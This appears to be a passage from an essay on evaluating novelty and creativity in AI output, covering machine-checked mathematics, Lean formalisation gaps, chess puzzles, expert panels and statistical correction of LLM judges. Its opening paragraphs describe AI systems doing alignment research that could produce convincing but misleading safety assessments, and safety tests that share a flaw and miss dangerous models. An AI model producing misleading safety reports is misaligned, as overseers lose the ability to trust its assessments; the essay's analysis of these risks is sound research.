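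Other kinds of AI research are better protected against such mistakes. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out in a comment that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people have to evaluate alignment using fallible judgement.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument about "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive.

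Adding more checks may not help if they share a flaw, a risk that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also describes. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If a shared flaw makes them miss the same models, all three will miss it 10% of the time, and anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

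The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, whose automated researchers looked for training methods to correct ten alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Their methods improved scores on safety benchmarks while preserving the models' capabilities, and outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. The best method also held up in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. But the automated researchers worked on failures that a benchmark could already score. Their success doesn't show that a model could judge which undiscovered failures to look for, which is a much fuzzier task.

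## Does novelty become measurable where correctness can be checked by machine?

In mathematics, programming and chess, a machine can reject nonsense before anyone judges whether a piece of work is creative. This removes a major weakness of novelty scores, since nonsense looks new. But a correct result may be old or trivial, and deciding how much it matters, or whether it is beautiful, still takes people who know the field.

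### What a machine can check

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Running code on test cases gives weaker evidence of correctness, because the code may fail on an input nobody tried. A chess engine can usually establish whether a move wins by searching the replies to it.

A statement can be correct and new but still worthless. "48,611 × 7 = 340,277" is true, and quite possibly nobody had written it down before, but it wouldn't interest mathematicians.

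Filtering out errors is still very useful. In the previous section's invented example, a weak judge that chose among 1,000 stories almost always picked nonsense. If a checker had removed the nonsense first, the story it picked would usually have been well above average, although the judge would still have overrated it. CreativityPrism applies such a filter in its maths task but not in its coding task.

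Machine-written mathematics has needed a filter for correctness. In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt looked over many of the proofs that language models had produced for a set of research problems. He told *Scientific American* ("Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?") that the models were "generating a huge amount of garbage", along with a few proofs that might be correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

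On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

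The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

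Even when Lean accepts a proof, somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This version is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could therefore prove it. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one can be more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the easy one.

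Of the 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

A later result has the same gap between what a paper states and what the machine checked. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding an "exotic" sphere, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The manuscripts also state that there are infinitely many, but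 the checked theorem doesn't cover that.

### How mathematicians sorted the results

Lean accepts a routine lemma and the proof of a famous conjecture in the same way, so mathematicians had to read the October results to sort them. Leech and colleagues rated results under five headings: significance, formalisation, originality, practicality and whether the result enables further work. A machine can settle only the formalisation, and even then a person has to check the statement.

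One of the most admired results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of this kind. Leech and colleagues called the result's significance "unprecedented" and its practical value "none". They quoted the verdict on its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper introduces a new technique for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

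The Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture got almost the opposite reaction. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, shares the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", but that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help. She also thought there might be another proof with a more natural construction.

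Experts could also say which results were surprising. In 2007, Aaronson helped pose a problem about building quantum operations, and the model's answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Another paper proved that randomness doesn't help computers with very little memory, which hardly anyone had doubted. Lean can't distinguish a surprising answer from an expected one, because it has no information about what researchers believed beforehand.

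For algorithms, part of the novelty can be measured as the improvement over the best earlier method, but the size of the improvement is a poor guide to its importance. The release included a faster Fourier transform, a basic tool for analysing signals, which cut the number of steps for *n* data points from the order of n log n to roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, leaving constant factors aside, this saves about a third of a trillionth of the work. Aaronson still counted it among the results he most wanted to study, because it broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

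These judgements are first impressions, and nobody collected them systematically. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) published comments from whoever sent them in. Xiaolei Wu wrote that the list included almost all the major open problems in group theory, but that some people were dismissing the problems solved in their own fields as unimportant. Roman Sauer called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative", although both used a trick from his own work. Henry Wilton expected checking and understanding the proofs in his area to take months.

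Opinion had also changed quickly. In August 2026 the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, wrote in *OpenAI, updated* (2026) that he thought AI could produce a huge number of results fit for a reasonable journal, but not necessarily a good one. Two months later, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the new proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for mathematicians under 40 (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

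### Unsolved problems as a test of novelty

A publicly listed unsolved problem provides a partial test of novelty. If many people want an answer and none knows of one, a correct solution is probably new. Judging novelty this way is easier than comparing an idea with the whole literature, because the people who keep the list have already done some of the searching.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, since a proof published decades ago is just as correct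 as a new one.

Even a fairly accurate list can produce this result. Suppose 5% of the problems on a list have a forgotten solution, and a model finds all of those but can solve only 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 problems, it will return 50 old solutions and 19 new ones, so 72% of its apparent discoveries will be old. Other invented figures give very different results:

| Problems with a forgotten solution | Other problems the model can solve | Old solutions among its answers |
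|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 72% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

The test therefore works best with problems that many people have studied, because at least one of them would probably have noticed a published solution. One example is the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems in April 2026, partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were easy questions nobody had tried. A month later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. The disproof is much stronger evidence of novelty than a solution to an obscure problem would be.

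Some solutions are only partly new. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* describes a ChatGPT proof that resembled earlier work by the mathematician Noam Elkies. The proof differed from his in important ways and solved one version of an Erdős problem more completely. A benchmark that labels each solution either "new" or "known" would misdescribe this proof.

A problem can also be unsolved even though the idea that solves it is not new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by its model Astra, and said at first that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. One of these, which improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high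 dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator that OpenAI's paper presented as its own.

The other showed that not every group, a basic structure in algebra, has a property called soficity. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but found the result less novel once he had studied it. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". They could differ about how much credit the combination deserves even if they agreed on where every idea came from.

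Missing citations make such ideas look newer than they are. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams said in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the AI proofs in a test of research-level problems lacked many citations, which might be called plagiarism in a human's work. The October manuscripts were also missing citations. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited other mathematicians to help correct them, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations in future releases.

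### New questions and concepts

A benchmark made of open problems can reward only answers to questions already asked. In 1873 Georg Cantor asked whether the real numbers can be paired off with the whole numbers, and proved that they can't. His discovery that some infinite sets are larger than others changed mathematics, but a benchmark built from the famous open problems of 1870 would have given him no credit. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

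New questions are easy to generate but hard to choose among. Lauren Williams told The Washington Post (2026) that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that the question probably isn't interesting. A machine could compute the answer from enough samples, but that wouldn't show that anyone should care about it.

Open problems avoid this difficulty because mathematicians have already decided that they are worth solving. As Wilton put it, "the value they have is the value we have given them." A benchmark made of such problems relies on that judgement. If AI systems choose the problems, it relies on their assessment of importance instead. Leech and colleagues, for example, report that the October release offered proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but note that AI systems had compiled the ranking.

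### Creative chess puzzles

In chess, the search that verifies a winning move can also indicate how hard the move is to find. For *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Google DeepMind trained models on puzzles from the website Lichess, then used reinforcement learning with rewards calculated from a chess engine's searches. One reward favoured puzzles with a single winning solution, and another favoured counter-intuitive ones.

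The idea behind the second reward is that a counter-intuitive move looks bad in a shallow search but proves to be winning in a deeper one. Suppose an engine looking three moves ahead gives a queen sacrifice a 5% chance of winning, but looking fifteen moves ahead raises this to 98%. The sacrifice should score highly. Capturing an undefended queen should score low, because it looks good at any depth. (These percentages are invented.)

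Reinforcement learning increased the share of counter-intuitive puzzles from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the existing puzzle collection. The researchers also rewarded diversity and realism to keep the model from repeating one successful trick or producing positions unlike those in real games.

This is a better measure of surprise than perplexity, because the engine confirms that the strange move works. But it measures what a shallow search misses, which may differ from what surprises an experienced solver. Experienced solvers learn to look for a queen sacrifice because it would be strange in an ordinary game. A position can also be missing from every database even though its central idea is a century old.

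The researchers therefore showed a booklet of the puzzles to three experts: the chess composition master Amatzia Avni and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. The engine had already established that the solutions worked. The researchers asked the experts to choose their favourites and explain the appeal, considering creativity, difficulty and aesthetic design. All three acknowledged the booklet's creativity, but it was a curated selection, so their praise is weak evidence of the quality of the model's typical puzzle.

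## How can a benchmark cover novelty without giving up validity?

In the chess study, an engine confirmed that the puzzles worked, and three experts judged the qualities the engine could not measure. No engine can confirm that a story works, and a benchmark may have to score thousands of stories, so its designers must decide how to use limited expert time. They can have experts judge every story, use a sample of expert readings to correct an automated judge, or send experts only the difficult cases.

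### Panels of professional writers

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranks language models using experienced writers rather than an automatic judge. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and others compare two responses to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them. They score each response as a whole and on eight separate qualities, including creativity, coherence and humour. Surge AI reports more than 5,000 such comparisons in its introduction to the benchmark.

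The results differ sharply from those of EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, an automatic benchmark. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and an LLM judge applies a rubric and compares responses in pairs. Surge AI says this judge, which runs on Claude 3.7, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time, which is worse than guessing between two responses. But the wording suggests that 43% was the lowest of several figures, and Surge AI doesn't say how many comparisons it comes from.

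In one example, the two methods disagreed over two stories written for the same request. The user had asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct, then second on EQ-Bench, wrote a story that compares time to "a hound circling a tree". An expert counted four metaphors in its first five sentences, and several experts all preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's judge strongly preferred Kimi's story for originality, coherence and avoiding clichés. It rated Gemini's story better at avoiding "poetic overload", but gave that too little weight.

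By August 2026, Kimi K2 Instruct ranked 33rd of 35 models on Hemingway-bench. Newer models account for much of the gap between the two rankings, but Kimi K2 Instruct also ranked only eighth among the ten models that Surge AI described in its introduction. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic judges fail, and it chose the examples. The ranking is still useful evidence that a model can score well with an LLM judge and poorly with professional writers.

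Surge AI doesn't state how many writers took part or what they cost. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $20 for an expert to spend half an hour on one story. At $20 per comparison, 5,000 comparisons would cost $100,000. Small differences between models are especially expensive to measure. In the August ranking, the second-placed model scored 1,075 and three models tied for twelfth place at 1,038. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, the second-placed model should win about 55% of its comparisons with any of the three. Reducing the margin of error on that figure to five percentage points would take nearly 400 direct comparisons and cost almost $8,000.

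A benchmark can use expert judges and still fail to cover novelty. Hemingway-bench includes emails and business documents as well as stories, and its ranking reflects overall quality. Surge AI's writers found that Qwen3 "often felt the most original", but that it made factual errors and its humour felt forced. Qwen3 Max ranked 31st. A user looking for original ideas would learn more from a separate creativity ranking than from the overall one.

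The clearest reason to pay experts is that they read slowly. One writer reported that a story by Kimi K2.5 made no sense at first but became clear in the third paragraph, and praised it as original. A hurried voter might have rejected it after the first paragraph. A benchmark could measure surprise more directly by stopping experts before the ending, asking what they expect to happen, and then asking whether the ending was both unexpected and convincing.

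### Correcting a judge with a few expert readings

A biased judge can still be useful if researchers measure its bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, does this with a small random sample of works that both the judge and experts score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula for LLM judges, which in words is:

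corrected average = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's score − expert's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 stories by one model an average originality score of 8.2 out of 10. Experts give another 100 stories by the same model an average of 6.0, while the judge gives those 100 an average of 8.0. The judge's scores are about 2 points too high, so the corrected average is 8.2 − 2.0 = 6.2.

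This correction removes the bias on average, however bad the judge is. But a bad judge also adds noise, and can make the result less precise than the expert scores alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, limits the damage with a weight *w*:

corrected average = expert average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

With w = 1, this is the basic formula again: 6.0 + (8.2 − 8.0) = 6.2. The best weight when judge scores are plentiful is

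w = r × SD(expert scores) / SD(judge scores)

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. If the two standard deviations are equal and r = 0.3, the corrected average is 6.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 6.06. The weaker the correlation, the closer the answer stays to the experts' own average.

The correlation also determines how much expert time the judge saves. With the best weight and plentiful judge scores, the variance of the corrected average is

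Var(expert scores) × (1 − r²) / n

where *n* is the number of expert readings. Without a judge, it would be Var(expert scores) / n, so *n* readings are worth n / (1 − r²). For 100 readings:

| Correlation between judge and expert | Worth with the best weight | Worth with the basic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

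The last column assumes that judge and expert scores vary equally. At a correlation of 0.3, the basic formula loses almost a third of the value of the expert readings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected judge is more precise than people alone only in some conditions, and that the correction needs a set of human-labelled works.

A judge that doesn't track surprise saves almost no expert time on scoring it. Tutone and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.01 between judge and volunteer ratings of surprise for human stories. With a correlation that low, 100 expert readings plus judge scores for a million stories would be about as informative as the 100 readings alone. Even a perfect judge would save a limited amount of time, because experts disagree. If they agreed with each other as much as journal reviewers do on average, a perfect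 judge would correlate with a single expert at 0.58, and 100 readings would be as informative as about 152 without the judge.

The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' also has to be measured among stories by the same model. A judge may easily tell GPT-3.5's stories from those of a much better model, yet fail to tell which of the better model's stories are original. A high correlation across both models would then exaggerate how much expert reading the judge saves. A correction estimated for one model also can't be applied to another, because the judge may overrate one by 2 points and the other by only half a point. Experts therefore have to read some work by every system in the ranking.

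*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied the approach to rankings of search results and tested it on a public benchmark and in a live product. Search is a favourable case because people can judge fairly easily whether a document answers a query. The mathematics works equally well for stories, but it corrects only averages. A developer can't use it to identify the most original of the 10,000 stories, so it doesn't make a poor judge safe to use for selection or training.

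### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another way to save expert time is to trust the judge only when it is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) estimates confidence by having a model imitate several human annotators and measuring how often the simulated annotators agree. It then sets a confidence threshold using pairs that people have already judged, so that verdicts above the threshold match human preferences at a chosen rate. A cheaper model judges first and passes uncertain pairs to a stronger one. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a benchmark can send the pair to an expert.

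On conversations where GPT-4 alone rarely reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed that rate while still judging almost 80% of pairs. But the guarantee is an average over all accepted pairs, so the errors can be concentrated among unusual stories. Suppose a judge is confident about 800 of 1,000 pairs of stories, gets 720 of those right, and leaves the other 200 to experts. It has met a 90% target, but in 60 of its 80 errors it could have mistaken an unusual, excellent story for an incoherent one. No expert would see those 60 stories, which are the ones a creativity benchmark most needs to recognise.

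Judges do make confident errors of this kind. In the study by Addis and colleagues, ChatGPT gave one story a 4 in all 20 runs, although four people had rated it joint second of ten. A system that escalated stories only when repeated runs disagreed would have accepted that score. Checking for order effects wouldn't be enough either. The judge that Singh and colleagues tested mostly gave the same verdict on creative quality in both orders, yet usually disagreed with a human reader.

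Researchers can find some of these errors by also sending experts a random sample of the confident verdicts. If experts check 40 of the 800 in the example, there is about a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 60 misjudged stories, and on average it will include three. Three may be enough to reveal a pattern, but the verdicts on the other 57 will remain wrong until somebody rereads those stories.

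The following comparison assumes a benchmark with ten models, 400 stories from each, and a cost of $20 each time an expert reads a story:

| Design | Expert readings | Cost of experts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read every story | 4,000 | $80,000 | Hard to repeat with the same panel |
| Experts read 100 stories per model to correct a judge | 1,000 | $20,000 | Corrects averages, not individual scores |
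| Experts read the 20% of stories the judge is unsure about | 800 | $16,000 | Misses confident errors |
| The same, with a 5% check of the confident scores | 960 | $19,200 | Finds few of the confident errors |
| Judge alone | 0 | $0 | Nobody knows how large the bias is |

The second design is usually the most efficient for ranking models, because random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's error on every quality the experts rate. If the judge assesses novelty poorly, the result will have a wide margin of error. The escalation designs make more sense when each verdict matters, as in a competition.

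### Testing a judge on the work it will score

A judge's accuracy on one kind of work is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. CrEval and the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained both did much worse on unfamiliar stories than on their own test sets. Researchers should therefore test a judge on outputs from the systems being ranked, with the same prompts and length limits, and test it again when stronger systems appear.

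A random sample may contain too few original stories to test a judge well. If one story in 50 is original, 100 randomly chosen stories will contain about two, and a judge could miss both and still look accurate. Researchers can add known difficult cases, such as published stories with an unusual form, fluent nonsense, and paraphrases of well-known plots. They should report the results on these cases separately, because a sample chosen to be difficult can't show how often the judge errs on ordinary output.

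Such a check need not take long. In the Ai2 study of research ideas, one professor checked 30 pairs in about five hours. For novelty, it also helps to have software search a stated reference set for the closest precedents, then have an expert judge whether the differences matter. This saves the expert some searching and shows whether people disagree about the facts or about their importance. The expert should still be free to name a precedent the search missed.

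### Reporting what a score leaves out

CreativityPrism rightly states that it leaves out "genuine novelty", but few people who see a leaderboard will read the paper behind it, so the omission should appear beside the ranking. A label such as "variety and craft, excluding originality" would warn readers that the highest-ranked model may not have the most original ideas. A list of abandoned metrics, with the human agreement and the judge's results for each, would also let other researchers retest them with better judges.

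Separate scores also show differences that an average hides. A model that scores 8 for craft and 4 for novelty has the same average as one that scores 6 for both, although they suit different users. Even an average for a single quality can mislead when professionals disagree because their tastes differ. Two models may both average 3 out of 5, one because every expert found it mediocre and the other because half the experts loved it and half disliked it. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 15,000 professional judgements for their benchmark and kept agreement and taste as separate signals. A benchmark can do this by publishing the whole distribution of expert ratings.

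The practical objection to separate scores is that buyers and journalists want a ranking, and if a benchmark doesn't provide a total, somebody else will calculate one. Benchmark designers can reduce the harm of a single total by publishing its weights and showing how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. Readers should know, for example, if a different model leads whenever novelty counts for more than a quarter of the total.

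Benchmarks that use pairwise ratings should also disclose that the ratings are relative to the models compared. Epoch AI excludes such ratings from its index of AI capabilities because the index requires scores on a fixed scale. One remedy is to include the same set of human and machine stories in every round as reference points. A model's win rate against the same 50 published stories, for example, could then be compared from year to year, provided the judges' standards don't change much.

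### Waiting for later evidence

Some evidence of novelty and value appears only after publication. Other researchers may build on an idea, editors may reprint a story, and mathematicians may use a technique to solve other problems. This evidence is attractive because it comes from people who had their own reasons to use the work and weren't asked to rate it.

Adoption is too slow to rank current models, because a model will be obsolete by the time researchers have used its idea for three years. Adoption also depends on publicity, since researchers can't adopt an idea they haven't seen, however good it is. Citations may also not match expert ratings, as Cortes and Lawrence found for conference papers.

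Delayed evidence is more useful for testing judges than for testing models. A benchmark could keep its 2026 works and scores unchanged and check in 2030 which scores had predicted later use of the works. If expert novelty ratings predicted later use and LLM ratings didn't, designers would have a good reason to keep paying experts. The LLM ratings would have to come from the original 2026 judge, since a newer one might have learned from its training data which works succeeded.

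### METR's tasks without an answer key

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a similar problem when it measures how well models can do AI research. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

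Research also involves choosing questions and deciding which results matter, so METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the results as verbal grades. Models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". The article also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with the second grade. The fairest summary is probably that the designs are improving but not yet clearly useful.

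The verbal grades are better than a time horizon in that they don't imply more precision than a few expert opinions can support. They are also clear to the people giving them, who design evaluations for a living and know which designs they would use. But the same people set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, so another laboratory might grade the same designs differently.

A second task avoids some of this subjectivity by testing models as judges of philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models fell short of human performance. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can score any number of models against those ratings.

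A creativity benchmark could copy this design by asking models to choose between stories that experts have already compared. It would be cheap and repeatable, and would cover a model's judgement of surprise and artistic merit. However, recognising a good story and writing one are different skills, so the designers should label the result "literary judgement" rather than "creative writing". They would have to keep the expert verdicts private, or later models might memorise them.

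METR sometimes gives no score for open-ended research. Its June report on Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026) describes a research task on which the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which a model does open-ended research and writes a report. METR considered the results alongside scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff.

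A written description can show a developer what went wrong, but it can't rank 35 models and is easier to soften than a number. For example, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summaries of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. Fixed grades that METR defined in advance would offer some protection against softening.

METR still has only a few tasks of this kind, and most of the human completion times in its new suite are estimates, as Faisal reports. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Measuring human completion times is also becoming more expensive as models improve. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

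Leaving these tasks out would give a misleading picture of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Even a rough grade for judgement helps correct the impression that one curve represents progress on all kinds of work.

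### The case for fully automatic benchmarks

Many groups can't pay for any of the expert designs. The story benchmark by lechmazur ranked 23 models on about 400 stories each. Having three experts read all 9,200 stories at $20 a reading would cost about $552,000, and the project probably wouldn't exist if it had required that. Cao and colleagues blame inefficient and costly human judgement for slowing progress in machine creativity. If only well-funded companies could run creativity benchmarks, they would also decide which kinds of writing count.

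Automatic metrics are also fast enough to use during development. A developer who changes a model every day needs to know by evening whether its stories have become more repetitive. An expert panel that reports next month is too late, but an imperfect metric may well detect a sudden change. Automatic tests are the practical choice for finding copied passages and repeated phrases in millions of texts, which are too many for any panel to read.

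Automatic tests are also easier to repeat than a panel's work, and outsiders can look for mistakes by trying another judge on the same stories. But a benchmark that uses a company's LLM as its judge may become impossible to repeat when the company withdraws the model. An open-weight judge avoids this, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

These arguments justify using automatic benchmarks, but not calling what they measure "creativity". A poorly funded group can publish scores for verbatim novelty, variety and instruction-following without claiming that they measure creativity. It can also use published expert annotations, such as the 8,618 by Saakyan and colleagues, to check whether its judge recognises novel expressions at all.

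Old expert readings can't correct a judge's scores for new models, because the judge's bias may have changed with the style of the stories. Laboratories and funders could pay for a shared set of new expert readings every year. One reading of each story, with 100 stories from each of 20 leading models, would cost $40,000 a year at $20 per reading, and every group that scored the same models could use the results.
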